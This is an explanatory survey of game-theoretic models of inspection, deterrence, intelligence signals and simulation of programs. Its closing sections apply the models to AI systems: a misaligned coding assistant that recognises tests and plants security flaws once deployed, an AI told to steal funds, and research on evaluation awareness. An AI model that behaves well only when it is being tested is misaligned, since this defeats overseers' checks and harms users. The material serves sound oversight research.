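In *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*, Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2023) drop the option of opening and let some states jam the rival's intelligence, which turns the signal into a coin toss. Only the state knows whether it can jam, but both sides know the probability the rival assigns to this. A state that has done nothing wrong will not jam, because an accurate signal protects it.

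Suppose the intelligence is 90% accurate. Each side gets 1 from its best outcome and 0 from its worst. The state gets 0.6 if it refrains and the rival leaves it alone, and 0.1 from an undeserved attack. The rival gets 0.6 from a justified attack and 0.4 from a mistaken one. The paper's formulas then give:

| Chance that the state can disrupt | 0 | 10% | more than 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack after a signal of harm | 47% | 47% | 89% |
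| Harmful moves, as a share of all cases | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Payoff of a state that can disrupt | – | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Payoff of a state that cannot | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Rival's payoff | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A state that can disrupt does at least as well as one that cannot. But as the rival grows more suspicious, no one gains and everyone may lose, including states that cannot disrupt. The rival attacks more readily, so it makes more mistakes. Ma and colleagues prove that greater suspicion makes neither type of state more likely to do harm. Total harm still rises in this example because states that can disrupt, which are more harmful, make up a larger share.

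When suspicion is high, a state that can disrupt would gain from convincing its rival that it had switched the technology off. A promise to keep it off isn't credible, because if the rival believed it, the state would earn 0.76 by switching the technology back on and only 0.58 by leaving it off.

The effect on the rival depends on both sides knowing how suspicious the rival is. In an example where only the rival knows this, Ma and colleagues find that a highly suspicious rival expects a higher payoff (0.735) than a less suspicious one (0.611).

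*Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) restores the state's option of opening its facility to inspection. In this model both sides know how well the disruption works, but only the rival knows how accurate its intelligence is. Better disruption technology again makes the rival more aggressive and lowers the payoff of a state that stays closed, so more states allow inspections. The state can also benefit from overestimating poor intelligence, because it then builds less often and the rival may refrain from attacking.

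### When being observed helps the observed party

In the bomb game, the state's payoff rises with the accuracy of the intelligence directed at it. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that the state would benefit from subsidising its rival's intelligence, for instance by leaking information. Barrachina Monfort reaches the same conclusion about an incumbent firm and a possible entrant, in a model he also published with Tauman and Urbano.

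In that model, the incumbent can expand its capacity to discourage entry, but the entrant cannot directly observe whether the incumbent has expanded. Suppose the incumbent earns 10 if it does not expand and the entrant stays out, 8 if it expands and the entrant stays out, 3 if it expands and the entrant enters, and 2 if it does not expand and the entrant enters. The entrant gains 4 by entering if the incumbent has not expanded, loses 4 by entering if it has, and gets 0 by staying out.

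Without a signal, the incumbent expands half the time, the entrant enters two-thirds of the time, and the incumbent's average payoff is 4.7. The incumbent has little reason to expand because an entrant that can't see the expansion won't react to it. If the entrant has a signal that is 90% accurate, the incumbent expands 90% of the time. The entrant stays out after every signal of expansion and enters after only 30% of signals of no expansion. The incumbent's average payoff rises to 7.9, while the entrant's stays at 0.

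Here, observation turns a costly investment into an effective deterrent, much like a first move, provided the incumbent knows how accurate the signal is.

In the inspection game, being observed does not affect the agent's payoff as long as inspections do not harm a compliant agent. This changes if disruption from each inspection lowers a compliant agent's payoff by 0.5. Under the strong penalty, the agent's average payoff is then −0.11 without a signal and −0.01 when the 90% signal is for sale, because the regulator seldom inspects compliant agents when it can buy that signal. Under the weak penalty, the 70% signal raises the agent's payoff from −0.44 to −0.35, but it also raises violations from 20% to 31.6% and does not benefit the regulator. An agent's willingness to be observed is therefore not good evidence that observation reduces violations.

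### When an agent would volunteer its plans

A policy of openness may suit agents in general but not in every situation. In the 2019 pricing model, a firm with high costs benefits when its competitor learns its price, because the competitor will also set a high price. A firm with low costs may prefer secrecy, and could try to keep its price secret by delaying its decision until the competitor has set a price. Fan and colleagues show that this never works. Delay reveals that the firm's costs are low, so among the firms that delay, the one with the highest costs would do better to act at once. The same reasoning then applies to the firm with the next-highest costs, and so on until no firm delays.

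Silence can reveal a violator in the inspection game too. Suppose a compliant agent can prove its compliance at some cost, and an inspection again costs it 0.5. In the strong-penalty example without a signal, proof is worth up to 0.11 to the agent. If proof costs less than that, every compliant agent supplies it, and only violators have a reason to stay silent. The regulator inspects every silent agent, so violating is no longer worthwhile. All agents comply, and the regulator's payoff rises from −1 to 0.

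Compliant agents may not prove their compliance if the regulator can buy a good signal. With the 90% signal for sale, they face so few inspections that proof is worth only 0.01 to them. If proof costs them 0.05, they may reasonably decline to supply it, which leaves the regulator with a payoff of −0.41 instead of 0. The low-cost state in the bomb game behaves the same way. It opens its facilities when the rival's intelligence is 80% accurate but keeps them closed at 90%, because the better intelligence already protects it fairly well.

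Silence is also less revealing if some innocent parties have strong reasons for secrecy. In the bomb game, high-cost states never open their facilities, so a closed facility doesn't prove that there is a bomb. *Intelligence on Weapons* (2016), an unfinished draft by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, studies one remedy, in which the rival can demand an inspection after a "bomb" signal and offer a reward for accepting it. If the reward is cheap enough, states with and without the capability to build a bomb both accept, and the rival doesn't attack. If it is too expensive and inspection is very humiliating, both may refuse, and the rival then attacks the innocent one as well.

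An agent that can easily change or disguise its plan can volunteer a compliant one whatever it intends to do, so the regulator learns nothing from the offer. The offer is informative only if a violator would lose more by abandoning the volunteered plan than it would gain from the lower chance of inspection. In the strong-penalty example, where the regulator buys the 90% signal 2/9 of the time, that gain is 0.89.

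## Several agents, several regulators

There seems to be no published theory of games with more than two players in which a player can buy information about another's plans. Solan and Yariv's 2004 article and Young and Belmonte's paper both cover only two players. Works that cite Solan and Yariv include studies of price leadership, market entry and spying in auctions, in which one party observes one other. *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games* (2024) is also limited to two players, and *Strategically Acting on Information* mentions competition among informed players only as a possible extension.

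Most regulators oversee many agents, and several regulators may have a stake in the same agent. The calculations below apply the inspection game's payoff table to these cases. They are new, and no published theorem supports them.

### Many agents and one inspection

Suppose a regulator oversees n agents under the strong penalty (b = 1, f = 4) but has staff for only one inspection. An agent no longer expects to gain from a violation once the chance of inspection reaches 20%. If the regulator picks an agent at random, each agent faces a 1/n chance of inspection, so one inspection deters at most five agents.

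Now suppose the regulator commits to buying a 90% accurate signal about every agent and then inspecting one of the flagged agents at random. Take an agent that violates while all the others comply. The signal flags it with probability 0.9. If there are also K false alarms, the regulator picks the violator with probability 1/(1 + K). Each compliant agent sets off a false alarm with probability 0.1, and the average of 1/(1 + K) is then (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(0.1n). The violator's chance of inspection is 0.9 times this, or

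9(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/n.

This comes to 20.3% with 44 agents and 19.8% with 45. The signals therefore let one inspection cover 44 agents instead of five.

The formula assumes that everyone else complies. If all the agents violate, the signals flag nearly all of them, and each faces about a 1/n chance of inspection, about the same as under random inspection. With six or more agents this chance is below 20%, so universal violation is also an equilibrium. From six to 44 agents, full compliance and universal violation are both equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which will occur.

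With 20 agents, for example, an agent's prospects depend on how many of the others violate:

| Other violators | Chance that the regulator inspects a given violator | Violator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | −0.98 |
| 1 | 28% | −0.40 |
| 2 | 22% | −0.10 |
| 3 | 18% | +0.09 |
| 19 | 5% | +0.75 |

Four agents that trust each other can therefore gain by violating together. With 40 agents, two are enough. With 20 agents, the regulator pays about 4.9 for signals and inspections if everyone complies, but if everyone violates, its total loss is 100, of which 95 is damage from the 19 violations it doesn't inspect.

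Random inspection has no such problem, because an agent's chance of inspection doesn't depend on what the others do. The signals create this dependence by directing the inspection towards violators, so each violator makes the others less likely to be inspected.

The problem arises because the number of inspections is fixed. If a regulator could hire more inspectors at a cost of 1 each, it would inspect everyone when it expected everyone to violate, since each inspection would prevent damage of 5.

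### What the signals cost

At 0.2 each, signals about 44 agents cost 8.8, and the regulator nearly always pays another 1 for an inspection. With enough staff, it could deter the same agents by inspecting each with a probability of 20%, for a total of 8.8. Buying a signal about every agent makes sense here only if the regulator is limited more by its number of inspectors than by its budget.

The regulator can instead buy signals about only m agents, chosen at random and in secret. A lone violator's chance of inspection is then 9(1 − 0.9ᵐ)/n. The table gives the smallest number of signals that keeps that chance above 20%. The costs assume full compliance and include inspections.

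| Agents | Signals needed | Cost with that many signals | Cost with a signal about every agent | Cost of random inspections, if staff allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.87 | 2.65 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.67 | 4.88 | 4 |
| 40 | 21 | 5.09 | 8.99 | 8 |
| 44 | 37 | 8.38 | 9.79 | 8.8 |

The cheaper policy also fails with fewer violators. With 20 agents and six signals, one other violator lowers a violator's chance of inspection to 18.9%, which is low enough to make violation worthwhile. With 20 signals, it takes three other violators to make violation worthwhile.

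### Setting an order of priority

Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon describe the same problem for a government with limited means of collecting taxes in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*. The threat of enforcement is enough to keep each person paying if most others pay, but it fails if most don't, because the government then has too many cases to pursue. They propose enforcing in a fixed order of priority.

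The same idea works with the signals. Suppose the regulator ranks the agents openly and always inspects the highest-ranked one that the signals flag. The top agent faces a 90% chance of inspection if it violates, whatever the others do, so it complies. The next agent can work this out, and knows it would escape inspection only if the signal missed it or a false alarm about the top agent drew the inspection. Its chance of being inspected is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and it complies too. The chance for the agent in position k is 0.9ᵏ, which stays above 20% down to the fifteenth, so fifteen agents comply without having to trust each other to do so.

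That is far fewer than 44, because the order deters the agents at the top more than necessary. A regulator can do better by going down the list and buying each signal only some of the time. It buys the top agent's signal with a probability just above 2/9, the rate that deters a single agent. For each later agent it raises the probability slightly, to make up for the chance that a false alarm has already used the inspection. The probability reaches about 91% for the thirty-fifth agent, and the regulator cannot raise it enough for a thirty-sixth, so this policy makes compliance the only equilibrium for up to 35 agents. With 20 agents it costs about 1.33, less than any policy in the table.

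The scheme still relies on commitment and on agents not paying each other. The top agent loses almost nothing by violating, since its chance of inspection is barely above 20%. If it violates, it draws the inspection and makes violation profitable for the agent below. A small side payment could therefore persuade the top agent to violate. To guard against this, the regulator would have to buy more signals than the minimum.

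The same three economists later put the theory into practice in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024). They rank taxpayers by expected revenue per unit of enforcement capacity. The tax office threatens a small group at a time and moves on to the next group once its members pay. They tested the method on 13,432 property taxpayers in a district of Lima, Peru, and estimate that it would raise revenue by 11.3% for the same number of collection actions. The estimate comes from a model of taxpayer behaviour fitted to the experiment, so it is less direct than a comparison of receipts. The tax office sees who has paid before it issues the next threats, whereas the regulator above has to rely on agents reasoning their way down the list.

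### Hidden guards and large groups

Jeremy Bentham's panopticon was a design for a prison in which isolated inmates could not see whether anyone was watching them. Jann and Schottmüller (2015), in *How Jeremy Bentham would defend against coordinated attacks*, model it as a game in which the danger again comes from many people acting together. A warden chooses how many guards to pay for, and each prisoner decides whether to revolt. The revolt succeeds if the rebels outnumber the guards. Rebels gain if it succeeds and lose if it fails.

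Suppose there are 99 prisoners, each of whom would gain 1 from a successful revolt and lose 4 from a failed one, the same stakes as under the strong penalty. A guard costs 1, and a breakout costs the warden 100. Jann and Schottmüller's formulas then give:

| | Prisoners can agree on a joint plan | Isolated prisoners see the guards | Isolated prisoners don't see the guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of guards | 99 | 20 | 0 or 1 |
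| Warden's average cost | 99 | 20 | about 1 |
| Chance of a breakout | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |

When prisoners can act as one, the warden has to match their full number. (If he hides the guards, he randomises between 0 and 99, and his average cost is still 99.)

Isolation helps because each prisoner has to worry about revolting alone. When prisoners can see the guards, either all or none of them could in principle revolt. To choose between these outcomes, Jann and Schottmüller assume that each prisoner sees the number of guards with a tiny error. A prisoner who sees nearly 99 guards thinks that someone else may have seen 99 or more and given up, and so gives up too. A prisoner who sees slightly fewer guards expects this and also gives up, and the same reasoning continues down to 20 guards. Similar reasoning that starts from an almost unguarded prison shows that everyone revolts if there are fewer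 than 20.

Hiding the guards does better still, even though rational prisoners will guess that the warden has economised. If they revolted often enough to make a breakout likely, the warden would pay for more guards, and revolting would no longer be worth the risk. Jann (2016), in *Multiple Equilibria in Markets and Games*, explains that this works for large groups because the number of rebels stays close to its average, so a few extra guards are enough. In the only equilibrium, a revolt by even one prisoner is rare, and each prisoner is in effect playing alone against the warden. In the example, a guard is on duty about 20% of the time, the same as the inspection rate for a single agent. Jann and Schottmüller (2021), in *Regime change games with an active defender*, restate the result for hidden defences in general.

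Universal violation persists in the one-inspection game because the regulator, unlike the warden, cannot adjust its response. It has one inspection however many violations it expects. Keeping the number of inspectors secret would not help, because the agents already know there are too few.

The panopticon also depends on keeping the number of guards secret. If prisoners found it out, the warden's cost would rise from 1 to 20, and Jann and Schottmüller note that whistleblowers could threaten such a system for this reason. Secrecy is not always best, since one visible guard prevents any revolt when there are four prisoners or fewer and the stakes are the same.

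### Two regulators and one signal

When several regulators oversee one agent, each would like another to do the work. Suppose that each of two regulators loses 5 from an uninspected violation, and that an inspection by either protects both. Suppose also that the strong penalty applies and that each regulator can buy the same 90% signal for 0.2. If both buy it, they receive the same report, and each pays for its own inspection.

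If each regulator buys with probability x, at least one of them buys with probability 1 − (1 − x)², and a violator's chance of inspection is 0.9 times this. The agent is indifferent when that chance is 20%, which gives x = 11.8%.

With two regulators, one that does nothing suffers damage only if the other also fails to inspect, so its average cost is 5q(1 − 0.9x), or about 4.47q, where q is the violation rate. Buying costs 0.3 + 1.3q, as it does for a single regulator. The two costs are equal when q = 0.3/3.17, or about 9.5%, compared with 8.1% for a single regulator. As the number of regulators grows, the violation rate approaches 11.1%.

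The agent still faces a 20% chance of inspection. Violations rise because each regulator is willing to buy information only if the problem is serious enough to justify acting even though the other regulator might deal with it.

The regulators can do better by giving the job to one of them and dividing the costs.

| Arrangement | Violation rate | Cost to the regulator that buys | Cost to the other |
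|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | 9.5% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| One does the job and pays for everything | 8.1% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| They split the price of the signal | 5.4% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| They split the price of signals and inspections | 3.7% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

When one regulator pays for everything, even that regulator is slightly better off than when neither has a fixed role. This arrangement is an equilibrium because the other regulator has no reason to buy. If the two split all the costs, violations fall to the rate that a single body would achieve if it cared about the damage to both regulators. But the regulator that buys would have to prove its purchases, since it could otherwise bill its partner for signals it never bought.

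Informed players can overuse information when using it reveals that someone has it. *Strategically Acting on Information* compares competition among such players to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They do better if they all hold back, but each does best by acting on the information while the others refrain. Regulators that shared a secret source might therefore use it too much, even though they buy too little from an open one.

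### Agents who compete

Rival agents affect each other even when the regulator has plenty of inspectors. *Cheating in a contest with strategic inspection* (Elaad and Jelnov, 2018) studies two athletes who may cheat to improve their chances of winning and an inspector who pays for each test. As tests become cheaper, both cheating and testing become less frequent. In the basic inspection game, by contrast, cheaper inspections reduce violations but leave the inspection rate unchanged.

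The required inspection rate can change if an agent's gain from cheating depends on what its rival does. Suppose that under the strong penalty an uninspected violation is worth 1 if the rival complies and 2 if the rival violates, perhaps because falling behind a cheat is especially harmful. With violations at 20%, a violation is worth 1.2 on average, and the regulator has to inspect 23.1% of the time. If the cost of an inspection halves, violations fall to 10%, the average value of a violation falls to 1.1, and the inspection rate falls to 21.6%. A bought signal that made violations rarer would also lower the required rate.

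Rivalry can also make enforcement harder as cheating declines. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) models a contest in which a contestant gains less from cheating when the rival is more likely to cheat. If a violation were worth nothing against a rival that also violates, the inspection rate in the example would rise from 16.7% to 18.4% as violations fell from 20% to 10%. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how much an agent gains by cheating when its rival also cheats.

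A regulator can also get information from an agent's rivals. In *On cheating, doping and whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Bruegger and Loertscher, 2008), a controller can ask the loser of a contest whether the winner cheated. This reduces both cheating and testing, and if the penalty is large enough, it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In the equilibrium described in an earlier version, *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing*, only a loser who also cheated accuses the winner, and the controller tests the winner only after an accusation. Presumably a loser who cheated and still lost has good reason to suspect the winner. Because the accusation comes after the contest, it can lead to punishment but cannot prevent the violation, whereas a report on the winner's plan could.

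A regulator may also learn something from who is ahead in a contest. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* finds that the leader has more reason to cheat than the contestant behind when audits are rare, but less when audits are common. Basing the chance of an audit on a contestant's position is more efficient than auditing everyone equally. Cheating becomes even less frequent if the auditor links the contestants' audits instead of drawing each one independently.

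### Dividing a budget among sites

An agent with several sites can respond to inspections at one site by moving the violation to another. Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, consider an inspector who divides a fixed budget among sites and a violator who can commit at most one violation. They work out every equilibrium and find that a larger budget can leave the inspector worse off.

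Two sites are enough to show this. Suppose a violation is worth 3 at site A and 2 at site B. Each unit of budget at a site reduces the violator's gain there by 1 and the inspector's loss by 1, from an initial 5. Deutsch and colleagues' formulas then give:

| Budget | Spent at A | Spent at B | Where the violation occurs | Violator's gain | Inspector's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | A | 2.1 | 4.1 |
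| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | A or B, equally often | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | A or B, equally often | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| more than 5 | at least 3 | at least 2 | nowhere | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 0.9, site A remains more tempting than site B, so the inspector knows the violation will occur at A and spends the whole budget there. With a budget of 1.2, the inspector could make A less attractive than B, so the violator starts to use both sites. Half the time the violation now occurs at B, which gets almost none of the budget, and both players are worse off. Deutsch and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down.

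The inspector would prefer to promise to spend only 0.9. Once the budget exceeds 5, the inspector can make violation unprofitable at both sites, and the problem disappears. A budget increase that leaves the total well below 5 may achieve very little.

In McCann and Dahan's *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, a smuggler hides several items at once, and an inspector decides where to send dogs, scanners and officers. The inspection teams vary in quality, the items vary in value, and each side is uncertain about the other's resources. They find that neither side's equilibrium strategy depends on how well the teams detect items, so the inspector gains nothing by keeping the teams' detection ability secret.

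They also estimate, from data on drug seizures and container traffic, that better information about the volume of shipments could raise the value of narcotics seized by up to $20.04 million a year at ports in California and $7.38 million in Florida. This information is about what the smuggler has, not where it plans to hide it. The estimate also assumes a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. In such a game better information cannot hurt the player who has it, so the model rules out the kind of harm that the 70% signal causes under the weak penalty.

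### When both sides buy information

If each side can learn the other's choice before making its own, there may be no consistent outcome. Suppose the regulator inspects exactly when it learns that the agent is violating, and the agent violates exactly when it learns that the regulator is not inspecting. If the agent violates, the regulator inspects, so the agent complies. But if the agent complies, the regulator does not inspect, so the agent violates. Better intelligence cannot resolve this, because neither side has a settled choice for the other to discover.

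Players can spy on each other in Solan and Yariv's 1998 paper. A spy can report the plan that an opponent held before doing any spying of its own, but if the opponent then learns something and changes the plan, the report is out of date. This difficulty keeps Young and Belmonte from simply giving each player an oracle, their source of occasional but certain answers.

Young and Belmonte suggest that both players could bid for the oracle, with access going only to the higher bidder. In the inspection game, the regulator would easily outbid the agent if both sides could see who had access and the oracle always answered. With access, the regulator would catch any violation, so the agent would comply and both would get 0. If the agent had access instead, it would violate whenever it saw no inspection coming, so the regulator would inspect every time. The regulator would then get −1 and the agent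 would again get 0. Access is therefore worth 1 to the regulator and nothing to the agent, so the agent has no reason to bid.

Their other suggestion is a game with several rounds, in which each player can pay to learn what the other did earlier. This removes the circularity because past actions can't change. But past actions reveal a player's future plans only to the extent that the player keeps behaving the same way.

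## When the agent is a program that can be run in advance

If the agent is a computer program, a regulator may be able to learn its plan by running a copy. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) model games in which one player, the simulator, can pay to learn exactly what the other player will do, and then makes its best reply. The simulated player knows the price, but either does not find out whether the simulation took place or cannot react to it.

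Running the agent's program in advance is like getting a signal that is 100% accurate, and unlike Young and Belmonte's oracle, it always gives an answer. Since 100% is above any deterrence threshold, cheap runs reduce violations in the inspection game under both penalties. At a price of 0.4, the agent violates 10% of the time in both examples, and the regulator's payoff rises from −1 to −0.5.

### A trust game

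In the inspection game, the agent can always act, and the regulator only decides whether to check. A regulator that has to approve a program before anyone uses it faces a different problem, because both sides lose something if it refuses. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and the results are calculated from them. The regulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Program behaves well | Program misbehaves |
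|---|---|---|
| **Regulator approves** | 2, 2 | −4, 3 |
| **Regulator refuses** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the only outcome is that the regulator refuses, just as the customer would not order from a supplier that would cheat. Both sides then get 0.

Suppose the regulator can pay 0.4 to run the program first, and then approves it only if it behaves well. Let q be the probability that the program misbehaves. Approving without a run is worth 2(1 − q) − 4q, or 2 − 6q. Running the program first is worth 2(1 − q) − 0.4. The two options are worth the same when q = 10%.

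Let s be the probability that the regulator runs the program. A well-behaved program wins approval either way and earns 2. A program that misbehaves earns 3 if the regulator doesn't run it and 0 if the regulator does, so it averages 3(1 − s). These payoffs are equal when s = 1/3. The regulator therefore runs the program a third of the time, and the average payoffs are 1.4 for the regulator and 2 for the agent.

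Refusal is still an equilibrium. If the program misbehaves at least 80% of the time, the regulator would find good behaviour too rarely to recover the 0.4, so it refuses without running the program. An agent that expects refusal has no reason to behave well.

Kovařík and colleagues find the same two kinds of equilibrium in their own example. Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant whose maker may have told it to steal the money, and she can pay $7,000 to simulate it. In one equilibrium, she simulates five times in six and the maker chooses theft 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average, and the maker gains $25,000. In the other, she walks away without simulating.

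Commitment would again help the regulator. If it announced that it would run the program 34% of the time and otherwise approve it, the agent would always behave well, and the regulator's payoff would be 1.86 instead of 1.4.

### How the price changes the equilibrium

| Price of a run | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | above 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator runs the program | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | never |
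| Program misbehaves | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | regulator refuses |
| Regulator's payoff | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent's payoff | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

As with noisy signals, a lower price does not make the regulator buy more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Each game has a finite number of prices at which an equilibrium can change abruptly. Between those prices, the simulator's strategy stays constant and the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the price. The agent in the trust game is therefore equally well off whether a run costs 0.2 or 1.2, but it would benefit if the price fell from 1.5 to 1.2.

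Refusal can persist even when runs are free, because a regulator that is certain the program will misbehave has nothing to learn from running it. A subsidy would remove refusal, since a regulator that earned money from each run would always run the program, and the agent would then always behave well. But in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) doubt that a true subsidy is possible, because a regulator paid to run the program will be tempted to do so less carefully and keep the money.

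Simulation can also make a game easier to solve. If runs are cheap and the payoffs contain no ties, each player uses at most two actions in any equilibrium, and a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. Ties are common, however. In the trust game, for example, refusing gives the same payoff whatever the program would have done. With ties, a simulation game can be as hard to solve as any two-player game, a problem for which no fast general method is known. The 2023 paper also proves that it is computationally hard to tell whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game.

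### Who gains from simulation

Simulation helps both players when a lack of trust is the only obstacle. Suppose both would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could commit to a single action. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation then creates an equilibrium that is better for both. The trust game meets this condition, but the inspection game narrowly fails it. An agent committed to complying gets 0, the same as without simulation, so only the regulator gains.

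In a zero-sum game, simulation never helps the simulated player. Suppose an agent picks a number from 1 to 10, pays the regulator 1 if the regulator guesses it, and otherwise receives 1. Without simulation, the agent wins 0.8 on average. If simulating the agent costs the regulator 0.4, the regulator always does it, and the agent loses 1 every time. This agent would try to make its program hard to run or understand, whereas the agent in the trust game has a reason to make it easy.

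The simulator can also end up worse off, even if simulation is free and voluntary. In one of the paper's examples, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when simulation is impossible. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which the simulated player in effect moves first and gets 2, while the simulator gets 1. Being able to spy hurt entrants in the chain-store game in the same way.

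Cheap simulation hurts both players if their cooperation depends on a secret. Kovařík and colleagues describe two business partners who would each earn 100 from a joint project, after which one of them has to protect the earnings with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the other partner doesn't try to guess the password, because a wrong guess leads to prison. With cheap simulation, that partner could predict the password and steal the money, so the project never starts.

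In some games, an intermediate price for simulation is best. Suppose either player can opt out, and the interaction is unfair to the simulator if simulation never happens and unfair to the player who is simulated if it always happens. The two will then cooperate only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive.

### Programs that make random choices in private

These results assume that a run reveals the exact action the program will take. A program may instead draw fresh random numbers each time, so running it or reading its code reveals only the probability of each action. The 2024 paper finds that this weaker kind of simulation is useless in the basic trust game.

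With the payoffs above, a regulator that learns a program's probability of misbehaving will approve it if that probability is below a third, because approval is still worth more than 0. An agent can therefore earn about 2.33 instead of 2 by submitting a program that misbehaves just under a third of the time rather than never. Approval is then worth too little to the regulator to cover the price of a run, however low that price is. The regulator therefore stops buying runs and always refuses.

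Simulation also doesn't help the regulator in the inspection game when the program makes private random choices. If the program violates with a 20% chance, the regulator is still indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting after running it, so the old equilibrium returns and the regulator's payoff is −1 again.

Kovařík and colleagues show that knowing the probabilities can still help if the regulator has a good option between full approval and refusal. Suppose it can also grant restricted approval, which the program cannot tell apart from full approval. If the program behaves well under restricted approval, each side gets 1. If it misbehaves, the regulator gets −1 and the agent gets 1.5. A regulator that knows the probabilities now gives full approval only to programs that misbehave at most 25% of the time, which leaves it with an expected gain of 0.5 from approving.

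At a price of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which 90% of programs misbehave 25% of the time and the other 10% always misbehave. The regulator runs the program in advance one time in seven and otherwise grants restricted approval. The payoffs are 0.35 and 1.29, compared with 0 for both players without simulation. Private randomness even helps when secrets matter, because a partner who has read the code can't learn a randomly generated password from it.

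A small cost of looking has a similar effect in markets. Morgan and Vardy (2013) find that in standard models of firms competing on quantity or price, a first mover gains nothing from committing if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the commitment. The advantage returns if the players are imperfectly rational.

### When some of the randomness leaks

A program's random choices may be only partly private, for example if someone learns something about the seed that generates them. In *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, Alon, Emek and colleagues (2010) measure how much a partial leak hurts a player in win-or-lose zero-sum games. In their model, the player randomises, and the opponent learns the answers to b yes-or-no questions about the resulting choice.

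Suppose a smuggler hides a package in one of 100 containers and an officer can open one. Without a leak, the smuggler succeeds 99% of the time. Each answer lets the officer halve the number of containers left to consider:

| Answers leaked | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler's chance of success | 99% | 98% | 92% | 68% | 0 |

If a player wins with probability q when the opponent learns nothing in advance, giving the opponent b yes-or-no answers about the player's plan reduces this to at most q raised to the power 2ᵇ. This is because b answers distinguish 2ᵇ cases, and the opponent can prepare a different reply for each. One reply defeats at least a share 1 − q of the player's choices, another defeats at least the same share of those that are left, and so on. Each further answer therefore squares the bound. When q is close to 1, the first few answers barely lower the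 bound and the next few lower it sharply. A player who would have won half the time wins at most 25% of the time after one answer and about 6% after two.

This assumes that the opponent picks the questions after seeing the player's probabilities. If the opponent has to fix the questions in advance and the player knows them, a few answers barely reduce the player's payoff in some games. In *A Prescriptive Approach for Playing Games*, Feldman notes the contrast with ordinary games of pure conflict, where seeing the other side's probabilities gives no advantage.

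A leak of this kind can be useful to a regulator. If the regulator could fix the seed so that the copy and the original drew the same random numbers, running the copy would again reveal the agent's exact action, and the trust game would regain its cooperative equilibrium.

### What a run in a test reveals

A test run predicts what the program will do in use only if the program can't tell the two apart or doesn't act on the difference. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters, using the example of an AI coding assistant. A company runs 1,000 tests and then uses the assistant 10,000 times, but only if it passes them all. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it wants to plant security flaws once it is in use.

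If a misaligned assistant planted flaws at random 1% of the time, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, and a clean record would reduce the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it recognises every test, it passes them all and plants flaws afterwards, so a clean record leaves the chance at 50%.

If a misaligned program reasons strategically but cannot recognise tests, it has to plant flaws at the same rate in tests and in use. Its best rate is about one flaw per 1,000 tasks. It then passes all the tests 37% of the time and plants about ten flaws in use. A clean record lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 27%, but the tests have still prevented most of the harm. More tests would further reduce the number of flaws, but the program would still pass them all about 37% of the time.

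Tests work better when the program also gains something from behaving well in use. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* describes an agent that gets a payoff of 10 for misbehaving in use, 1 for behaving well and 0 if it fails a test. With one test, its best choice is to misbehave 44% of the time. This falls to 17% with three tests and to zero with nine or more. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen find in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024) that if the tester cannot commit to a policy, testing helps only when the program cannot tell a test from the real task.

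Even rare clues can undo this. If the coding assistant sees something that could appear only in real use in more than about one use in 1,000, its best plan is to behave perfectly until it sees such a clue, which means it passes every test, however many there are.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that current AI models distinguish records of tests from records of real use well above chance, and that newer models do so better. The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites some experiments in which behaviour changed and others that found small effects at most.

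A test that the program sometimes recognises is a signal with misses but no false alarms. In the trust game, suppose a program that means to misbehave recognises some of the runs and behaves well in those. At a price of 0.4, the cooperative equilibrium changes as follows:

| Share of runs recognised | 0 | 25% | 50% | 65% | above 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator runs the program | 33% | 44% | 67% | 95% | never |
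| Program misbehaves | 10% | 13% | 20% | 29% | regulator refuses |
| Regulator's payoff | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0 |

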